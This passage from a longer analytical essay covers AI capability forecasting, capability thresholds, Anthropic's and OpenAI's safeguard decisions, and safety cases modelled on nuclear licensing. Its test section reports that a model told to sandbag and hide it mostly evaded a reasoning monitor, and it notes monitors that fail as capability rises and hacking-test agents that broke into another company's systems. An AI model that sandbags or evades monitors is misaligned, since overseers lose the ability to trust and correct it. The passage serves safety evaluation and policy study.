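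Later events support Schneider's warning about users. In 2011 climate modellers adopted a high-emissions pathway called RCP8.5, which was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. In *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future but had come to be treated as the expected one. Many studies of climate impacts called it "business as usual", and news reports often repeated this without the caveats. RCP8.5 would have required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and implied nearly 5°C of warming by then, while Hausfather and Peters thought the policies of the time would lead to about 3°C. They worried that exaggerating the likely warming would make the problem seem hopeless.

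Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions* (2020), pointing out that total global emissions from 2005 to 2020 had been within 1 percent of it. But pathways that separate widely by 2100 can be close together for the first fifteen years, so this match is weak evidence about the end of the century.

For a developer choosing a date, Schneider has the better argument, because the choice implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, a developer that decides to be ready in month 9 is acting as if the chance of arrival by then were 10 percent. Colleagues can challenge that number only if someone writes it down. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the future depends on choices, and a company that forecasts its own models is partly forecasting its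 own decisions. But it can state what its forecast assumes about those decisions. Lifland and colleagues, for example, now think an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Four AI scenarios for 2030

The best-known scenarios for AI progress follow the IPCC's old practice of not assigning probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four futures this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four. The two teams worked together, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

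Each scenario has a historical parallel and an estimate of AI's time horizon in mid-2030, which is the length of the longest software task it could complete with a 50% success rate. The OECD team started from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Historical parallel | Assumption | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Airliner speeds after 1960 | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours |
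| Progress slows | Discovery of antibiotics | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Moore's law for computer chips | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Cost of DNA sequencing | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

The OECD team counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so each of these days contains 24 working hours. The 24 days in the third scenario are therefore about 14 forty-hour weeks of human work.

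The experts the team interviewed mostly expected something between the second and third scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues say the set isn't exhaustive, since progress could, for instance, continue until 2027 and then stop. They also call the 10 percent in the last scenario "relatively arbitrary", and changing it shifts the dates by years. AI would reach the level they describe in 2027 at 30 percent, in 2030 at 10 percent, in 2034 at 3 percent, and in 2037 with a constant doubling time.

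The paper's evidence ends in October 2025, and its software figures are already out of date. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, passed the "stalls" figure for 2030 in the month the OECD published the paper. By November 2026, progress on this measure had been faster than in the fastest of the four scenarios. The "continues" path reaches about 10 hours by then and the "accelerates" path about 12, but METR measured recent models that month at about a work week, or 40 hours. METR's January change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, and raising both paths by the same amount still gives only 16 and 18 hours.

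Two other sets of scenarios don't give a company a date either. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the British government's science office, has five scenarios in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Progress stalls in none of them, and GO-Science expects some gains even after a significant slowdown, as people find better ways to use existing models. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

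The number of CFG scenarios of each kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is, because CFG selected scenarios partly for their relevance to policy. The team reduced 25 uncertain factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 2^9 = 512 possible combinations of answers. It then removed the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. CFG left out the possibility of powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". The nine questions also don't cover whether a leading company would cross a threshold in its scaling policy without having the safeguards ready, which was one of the original 25 factors. A company that wants to test its safety commitments would have to add that question.

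### What could a company decide from these scenarios?

A company can turn the OECD scenarios into dates by choosing a capability level that worries it. Suppose it thinks danger begins at a time horizon of 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If the first doubling takes d months and each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

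months, or simply d × n if q = 1. The table applies this to the OECD team's starting point, and then to METR's November figures of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Scenario | Date of reaching 500 hours, from the OECD's starting point | From METR's November figures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates (q = 0.9) | November 2028 | November 2027 |
| Progress continues (q = 1) | February 2030 | December 2027 |
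| Progress slows (q = 1.3) | August 2038 | June 2028 |
| Progress stalls after one more doubling | Never | Never |

The two sets of dates don't overlap. A company that took its bracket from the OECD paper would expect to have until at least late 2028 to prepare, and would probably be too late if recent growth continues. But the newer set is suspiciously narrow, since it relies on a recent doubling time measured on a new set of tasks, and projections from fast short-term trends have overshot before. A sensible bracket would take its fast end from the new figures and its slow end from the old ones.

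The fast end of that bracket is November 2027. If strengthening security takes twelve months, a company needed to start last month to be ready by then. It can decide to begin now without assigning probabilities to the slower scenarios, unless it thinks the fast one is too unlikely to justify the cost. If progress stalls, the company will have spent money on security it needs less urgently, though that security will still protect its current weights, which are also worth stealing.

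Misuse filters are different because they block legitimate work if switched on too early. The company could build and test them now, then switch them on when a model shows the ability they are meant to contain or when tests can no longer rule it out. The hacking filters may be needed first, because in one variant of the OECD's "stalls" scenario, AI keeps improving at narrow tasks such as coding and mathematics. A model might then cross a hacking threshold while still far from the biology threshold.

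## What do companies assume when tests cannot settle how capable a model is?

A company that plans to turn on safeguards when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability has to decide what counts as ruling it out. When Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025, and OpenAI in July 2025 and August 2026, each company treated its model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has so far not done the same for the threshold on automating AI research, although its tests for that ability have also stopped giving clear results.

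### Why a test score is only a range

Test scores can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its results a lower bound, because others may get more out of the model with better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools. Testers also run short of time. The UK's AI Security Institute examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

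Safety training lowers scores because a model that refuses a dangerous question gets no marks for it, even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore scores its biology tests twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer. It compares the results with an "indicative threshold", usually based on how well human experts do.

| Biology test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
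|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The refusals change the verdict only on the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up in a laboratory. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Doing the same here would give 38 of 44, or 86 percent. Counting refusals as correct also means that better safety training can make a model look more dangerous. OpenAI thinks this explains most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores.

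A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging, although these results are not evidence that Astra does so without being told to.

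Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the score no longer gives an upper limit on its ability. Even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests for this reason, and thinks two of the four biology tests above may also be becoming too easy.

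Scores can also overstate ability. The flaws in ExploitBench were public, and on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. Small tests add sampling error in both directions. Astra fixed 78 percent of 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. If those are a random sample of such bugs, the 95 percent interval is about 63 to 88 percent.

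Even an accurate test score may not predict how useful a model is in practice. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. A model that answers written troubleshooting questions well may still help a beginner little at the bench. The gap between test results and real use can be smaller in hacking. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser, but OpenAI's experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

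### Over the threshold until shown to be under

Tests may narrow a model's ability only to a range. If a capability threshold falls within that range, the tests have not settled whether the model has reached it, and the company needs a rule for what to assume. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. This is a conservative assumption, since only the upper end of the range determines whether the safeguards are required.

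Because developers can hardly ever exclude a dangerous ability completely, a company has to decide how small a chance it will ignore. The weighing of costs behind the quantile rule applies here too. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, A the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless model, and B the harm from leaving them off a dangerous one, the safeguards are worth having when

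p > A / (A + B)

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave such a probability when it announced the decisions described below, so outsiders can't tell how cautious the companies were.

### Two precautions in biology

Anthropic began preparing stronger protections before it had the model that might need them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction not to need them. But it had improved on some of the biology tests, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or over the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to launch its next top model with the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to start finding faults in its safeguards.

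That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was under the ASL-3 threshold, though it had not shown that the model was over it. The company did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level of protection, and judged that Claude Sonnet 4, whose gains were more modest, did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold.

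The decision introduced misuse filters and more than 100 security controls. Anthropic expected the filters to moderately increase its computing costs and to block some legitimate questions, but it gave no figures for either.

Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The laboratory trial Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and the company never withdrew the protections, though it had said it might. More than a year later, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that a newer model had the ability. So if the protections came too early, they were probably early by little more than a year.

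A failure in the safeguards may have mattered more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company then revised the more favourable assessment it had published in February. Anthropic had been cautious about what its models could do but had assumed that its filters were on.

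OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's scaling policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the company from releasing a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that here too the preparations came first, and that OpenAI had described them in June 2025.

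Fourteen months later, OpenAI still called the designation a precaution. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four biology tests, including the two that may be saturated, and OpenAI says laboratory studies could change its conclusion. The thresholds are also rough. The virology threshold comes from the scores of 36 experts.

OpenAI uses refusals, blocks and account bans to create "meaningful friction" for misuse. These safeguards presumably also hinder some legitimate researchers, because they cover material with both peaceful and harmful uses. After more than a year of using them, OpenAI has not established whether its models can do what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

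### GPT-6 Astra and hacking

OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release for a model at the "Critical" level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

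On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated the model Critical. It released Astra two days later.

OpenAI had gathered much stronger evidence by then. Because ExploitBench might have measured memory, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI's experts also watched the model break into a well-defended browser and take full control of a well-defended operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas.

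Results from outside tests were more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

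The August 7 precaution therefore looks justified, though it is less clear that Astra meets the full definition, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Still, OpenAI had a working attack within weeks, and that is much harder to dispute than a score on a written biology test.

This designation placed a heavier burden on OpenAI than the two in biology. OpenAI stopped all work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of these workloads were still paused. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, and OpenAI restarted a large paused run only on August 28. Monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored work. OpenAI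 extended similar monitoring to its customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost" in its *Safety overview* (2026).

The safeguards also limited what users could do. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Part of the delay came from OpenAI pausing some training for two weeks after agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident and the designation required many of the same repairs, so one can't say exactly how much of the delay each caused.

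### When has AI automated AI research?

The thresholds for weapons and hacking concern what a model can do in someone's hands. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns the pace of a whole company or field, which is harder to test. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines either of two things:

- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
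- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The earlier rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic can measure some of this, but every part of the definition also requires judgement.

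| Part of the threshold | What Anthropic can measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Models could replace the research staff | Scores on research tasks | Whether the models could do the rest of the job |
| The cost is competitive | Salaries and the price of computing | How much computing the whole job would take |
| Progress has doubled | Capability scores over time | Which scores to use, and how fast progress would be without AI |
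| Automation plausibly explains much of the doubling | Growth in staff and computing | How much of the remaining gain is due to AI |
| Further acceleration is likely | The trend so far | Whether it will continue |

Whether Anthropic's threshold is met depends on judgements about what caused the progress. In the company's example of a normal year, computing and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain, or ninefold in total, so an 81-fold gain would count as a doubled pace. If computing grew 27-fold and algorithms improved threefold, the extra progress came from computing and the threshold is not met. If computing grew threefold and algorithms improved 27-fold, the extra progress came from research, and Anthropic would have to judge how much of that research was due to AI and how much to other causes, such as a large group of new employees.

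Anthropic has already revised the definition twice. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant the pace. In July it addressed the possibility that AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. For example, AI might help raise the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to ninefold in a year when computing does not grow. The total gain would still be ninefold, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. But if growth in computing resumed, progress would jump, and the company would have had no formal warning. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

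The burden of proof also differs. In 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold to avoid the stronger safeguards, so doubt about Opus 4 led to more protection. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the automated research threshold met only if it determines that the threshold has been met, so doubt leaves things as they are. The word "plausible" makes the definition somewhat more cautious, but it applies only to the cause of a doubling in progress, and Anthropic must first conclude that progress has doubled or will double.

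### How the Risk Reports state uncertainty

Anthropic explains such judgements in its Risk Reports, which it began publishing when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company describes its evidence and safeguards for each threat, then rates the remaining risk in words such as "very low" or "low".

In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. In an updated version of the review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR pointed out that the model had mostly saturated the tests of autonomous work. Anthropic had also relied on a survey of its own staff. Employees understand their jobs in more detail than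 any test can capture, but their employer has much to lose if the model is found to be that capable.

METR was more favourable about a separate report on sabotage, meaning deliberate harm by a model that its developer relies on. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed, although it found several steps of the argument weak. METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company can't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

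Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could not yet replace its researchers, especially senior ones, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's evaluations, reports that the model beat top human performance on every automated research task. Progress had also risen above the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to human research. Scores were erratic across models. On a task to make a program run faster, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup, Opus 4.6 a 190-fold one, and the older Opus 4.5 a 252-fold one.

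Anthropic later placed Claude Mythos 5 well below its human engineers and wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. In August, according to a Benzinga article on Webull, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was again less confident because its most concrete tests were saturating. It rated the risk from automated research as low. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled within a year. That finding uses a different baseline from the policy, but it leaves less room for error.

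The August report also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. This could mean that its best guess rose, or that only the top of its range did. If, for example, its best guess stayed at 0.1 percent while the highest figure it considered credible rose from 0.3 to 2 percent, that would call for better tests and a fallback plan, whereas a tenfold rise in the best guess might call for withdrawing a model. Publishing a range instead of only a verbal rating could show which change had occurred.

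A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls the revised biology rating a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The February rating was too favourable because Anthropic did not know about a gap in its filters. No analysis of the models' abilities would have revealed that gap.

The reports also go out of date quickly. The one published on August 14 covers events up to July 15, and Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month now seems like quite a while. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review but had not.

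### Are companies cautious only when the safeguards are ready?

In the two biology decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI had both prepared their safeguards before they declared that a model might need them. This could be because companies admit to a danger only when they are ready for it, or because honest and careful companies prepare early. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases in which the tests were unclear and the safeguards were not ready.

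Astra was such a case, and it is evidence against the cynical reading. OpenAI did not have all the necessary controls in place on August 7, but it announced the possible danger anyway and stopped the work that fell short. However, it released the model less than four weeks later, a much smaller sacrifice than the years some security work might take. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion if the safeguards had needed two years.

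The evidence on automated research is more troubling. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, though it had doubts. Crossing it would have required the company to explain the main risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this work anyway, because it had already promised sabotage reports on all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It could write a report straight away, but the safeguards it now recommends for the research threshold include security against the best-resourced states, which no one expects to be ready soon. The company also no longer treats doubt about whether a model has crossed that threshold as a reason to act.

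OpenAI has drawn a similar line in biology. It treats Astra as High, a level for which it has safeguards, but not as Critical, a level for which it is only beginning to prepare them. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. It was far below on most of them, but on one it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 experts. Its conclusion that Astra is not Critical may well be correct, but it rests on tests that the company describes as a lower bound.

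Some of this difference is defensible, because the probability at which a company should act rises with the cost of the safeguard. If a set of filters costs 1 unit and prevents a harm of 99 units, the company should act when the chance of danger reaches 1 percent. If security against states costs 30 units and prevents the same harm, the threshold is 23 percent. But uncontrolled automation of AI research could do far more damage than most misuse of a single model. If the harm is also 30 times greater, the threshold falls back to 1 percent.

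Before testing a model, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the probability of danger at which they would act and the test results that would rule a danger out. Outsiders could then easily check whether the companies demand more evidence of danger when their safeguards are late.

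## Can a safety case rest on a range of capabilities?

A developer that doesn't know exactly how capable its model is can still argue that the model is safe up to a stated level of ability. The argument no longer applies if the model or a later version passes that level. Developers would make this argument in a safety case, a kind of document that Britain formally introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Nuclear engineers have spent decades working out how pessimistic a safety case should be when its inputs are uncertain.

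### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case makes a top-level claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and applies the idea to developing a model as well as releasing it. The argument gives reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence supports those reasons. The assumptions are the things the argument relies on without showing that they are true.

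People writing safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A low test score supports that claim only if someone explains why a model that fails the test could not carry out such an attack.

Suppose a developer offers a model to the public and keeps releasing improved versions. It measures hacking ability by the model's 50 percent time horizon on hacking tasks. Its tests put the horizon at 10 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 20. The developer thinks users with better tools could at most double the horizon, so it doubles the interval's upper end and takes 40 hours as the top of its range. It has evidence that its filters and monitoring would contain a model with a horizon of up to 60 hours.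 All of these numbers are invented.

| Part of the case | With a point estimate | With a range |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model is safe to offer to the public | The model is safe to offer to the public while its horizon is below 60 hours |
| Argument | A 10-hour model can't break into well-defended systems | The safeguards contain any model up to 60 hours, and this one is at most 40 |
| Evidence | A test result of 10 hours | An interval of 5 to 20 hours, and trials of the safeguards against much stronger attackers |
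| Assumptions | The tests drew out the model's full ability | Users can't more than double the measured horizon |

To show that its safeguards work across the range, up to a 60-hour model, the developer has to test them against attackers more capable than its own model. It probably has to hire expert human hackers for this, which is more expensive than running a benchmark, and they may not attack the way a 60-hour model would.

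The pessimistic end of a range is sometimes the low end. If the developer uses a second AI model to monitor the first, it should assume that the first model has the highest capability consistent with the evidence and that the monitor has the lowest. Using one best guess of "how good our models are" for both would hide this difference.

### When does the case lapse?

The developer has to act before its model reaches the 60-hour ceiling. Suppose it tests once a month and needs another month to restrict or withdraw the model. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(2/3.6), or about 1.5, in those two months. The developer must therefore treat the case as lapsed once the top of the range reaches about 41 hours. The top is now 40 hours, so the next update will probably end the case. A developer that looked only at the test result of 10 hours would think it had about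 seven months left.

When a safety case lapses, the developer has lost its reason for calling the model safe and needs better safeguards or a different argument, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an early statement of the idea for advanced AI, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

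As models improve, the argument from inability is usually the first to fail. But control measures also work only up to some level of capability. OpenAI's monitor for deliberate errors worked on GPT-5.6 Sol but missed most of GPT-6 Astra's, so a safety case that relied on it would no longer have held for Astra.

A case can also lapse without any rise in test scores. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The developer in the example should therefore write down other conditions that end its case, such as a new kind of failure or a much longer task than any it has tested.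 A fixed end date is also useful in case those conditions miss something. Clymer and colleagues proposed that each case should cover a fixed "deployment window", after which the developer would need to justify the deployment again.

### Two ways to license a reactor

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, gets too hot. US rules limit the cladding to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and limit how much of it may oxidise. The owner can't test this by breaking the main pipe of a working plant, so they have to calculate the temperature and oxidation from many uncertain inputs.

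In a conservative analysis, the analyst sets each input pessimistically. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, describes conservatism as "being on the safe side", for example by using a radiation dose above the best estimate. In 1974 the United States required this approach for analyses of emergency cooling, in detailed instructions called Appendix K. Among other things, analysts had to assume that the reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power and that the fuel would produce 20 percent more heat after shutdown than a standard estimate gave.

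The alternative is called best estimate plus uncertainty. The analyst uses a realistic model of the reactor, gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, and runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random. This produces a distribution of peak temperatures, and the analyst checks that a high percentile is below the limit.

The analyst needs only 59 random runs. The chance that all of them come out below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent, so the analyst can be 95 percent confident that the hottest run is at or above it. If that run stays under 2,200°F, the analyst can be equally confident that at least 95 percent of the modelled accidents do too. The method works for any shape of distribution, but only if the model and its input distributions are right.

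The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved to this approach in steps. In 1983, its staff decided to let companies use statistics to justify relaxing any pessimistic assumption that the rules did not strictly require. The staff later recommended dropping the requirement to use Appendix K, telling the commissioners that improved knowledge of emergency cooling had made such prescriptive rules unnecessary. Research since 1974 had shown that the required calculations greatly overstated the danger. The calculations also restricted the operation of some reactors, which raised the cost of electricity, and poorly represented what would happen in a real accident.

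The commission changed the rule in September 1988. Companies could now use realistic models if they accounted for the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. NRC guidance accepted 95 percent as high enough. The limits stayed the same, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had noted in its review of the proposal. According to the final rule (NRC, 1988), one commissioner had asked whether to set an explicit degree of conservatism, and the committee had asked whether the old method should eventually expire. Companies may still use it.

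In practice, most analyses mix the two approaches. Modro (2015), in slides for the International Atomic Energy Agency, listed four options, ranging from fully conservative to risk-informed. In the best-estimate option, the analyst uses a realistic model and accounts for uncertainty in the inputs, but still makes pessimistic assumptions about which safety equipment will work. Regulators can also revisit one assumption at a time. Travers (2000), in *Final Rule*, asked the commission to relax the 2 percent power assumption so that some plants could produce slightly more electricity.

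AI developers are closer to where the nuclear industry was in 1974 than in 1988. The NRC relaxed its rules in 1988 after years of experiments on a physical process that was the same in every plant, whereas each new AI model may behave differently from the last. AI also has no equivalent of the 2,200°F limit, which applies to every plant and stays the same when the method of calculation changes. A developer can reasonably use distributions where it has data, such as on the noise in its test scores. A pessimistic assumption is easier to defend where it has almost no data, such as on whether a foreign state will try to steal its model weights.

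### Five pessimistic inputs

Pessimistic assumptions have a cost when an analyst uses several of them at once. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly damage from misuse of its model by multiplying five quantities:

- the number of people who try to misuse it
- the share of them who get past the filters
- the chance that the model then gives them real help
- the chance that an attack succeeds
- the damage per successful attack

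Suppose also that the inputs are independent and lognormal, and that the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1. This is only approximate for the chances, which can't exceed 100 percent. The 95th percentile of each input is then e^1.645 (about 5.2) times its median. If the developer sets every input at its median, the damage comes to $1 million.

If it sets every input at its 95th percentile, the damage is

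e^(5 × 1.645) ≈ 3,700 times the median, or $3.7 billion.

But it would be a remarkable coincidence for all five inputs to be that bad in the same year. When quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and the variances of independent logarithms add as well. The logarithm of the damage therefore has a standard deviation of √5, and its true 95th percentile is

e^(√5 × 1.645) ≈ 40 times the median, or $40 million.

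The stacked estimate is more than 90 times the true 95th percentile, and the chance of damage exceeding the stacked estimate is about 1 in 8,500. If the developer had promised to release the model only if it was 95 percent confident that the damage would stay below $100 million, stacking would lead it to hold back a model that met the standard. The analyst would have to set all five inputs at the 77th percentile to get the correct estimate.

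Excess caution can also make a case less honest. The developer could quietly reset two of the five inputs to their medians and still report $139 million, more than three times the true 95th percentile. The case would still look cautious, and a reader could not tell how much caution was left.

Setting every input at its best guess, by contrast, underestimates the average damage. A few very bad years raise that average to e^(5/2) times the median, or about 12 times. A developer that multiplied five point forecasts would expect $1 million of damage a year when the long-run average was $12 million.

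### What if the errors have a common cause?

The $40 million figure assumes the five errors are independent, and in an AI safety case they usually aren't. If tests understate the model's capabilities, more people will find it worth misusing, it will give them more help, and their attacks will succeed more often and do more damage. The table shows what happens as the correlation between the logarithms of each pair of inputs rises.

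| Correlation | 95th percentile of damage | Chance that damage exceeds $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | 2% |
| 0.25 | $180 million | 7% |
| 0.5 | $580 million | 12% |
| 1 | $3.7 billion | 18% |

When the inputs are perfectly correlated, the stacked estimate is exactly the 95th percentile and contains no extra caution. An analyst who corrected for stacking by setting each input at the 77th percentile would report that $40 million had a 5 percent chance of being too low, when the real chance was 23 percent.

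Even the pessimistic stacked estimate can be too low if one mistake affects every best guess. If each of the five inputs is six times the analyst's best guess, the typical damage is 6^5 times the analyst's estimate of it, or about $7.8 billion, which is twice the stacked estimate.

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards is riskier still. Suppose tests suggest that each of a model's three safeguards fails 5 percent of the time. A cautious analyst doubles this to 10 percent and concludes that all three will fail together 0.1 percent of the time. But if there is a 1 percent chance that a single trick defeats all three, perhaps because the developer built the filters from the same model they protect, the true rate is about 1.1 percent, 11 times the analyst's cautious estimate.

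Separating the shared uncertainty from the rest helps with this. In the row with a correlation of 0.5, suppose that uncertainty about capability accounts for the shared half of the variance in each input. If capability matches the developer's best guess, the 95th percentile of damage is only $13 million. If capability is at the 95th percentile of its range, the median damage is about $340 million. The developer can then solve for the capability at which the 95th percentile of damage reaches its $100 million limit, which is at about the 71st percentile of the capability range. The safety case holds only below that level.

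That is more useful than the overall 12 percent in the table. It gives the developer a level to watch for, and it shows that better capability tests would help this case more than a better estimate of the damage per attack.

### Can experts supply the numbers?

Nobody has good data for most of these inputs, so a developer would have to ask experts for ranges. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues gave experts results from a hacking benchmark and asked them to estimate probabilities in an attack scenario. The researchers found the approach promising but in need of improvement. The experts in such a study all see the same benchmark, so a misleading one may make them all wrong in the same direction, as forecasters were about AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

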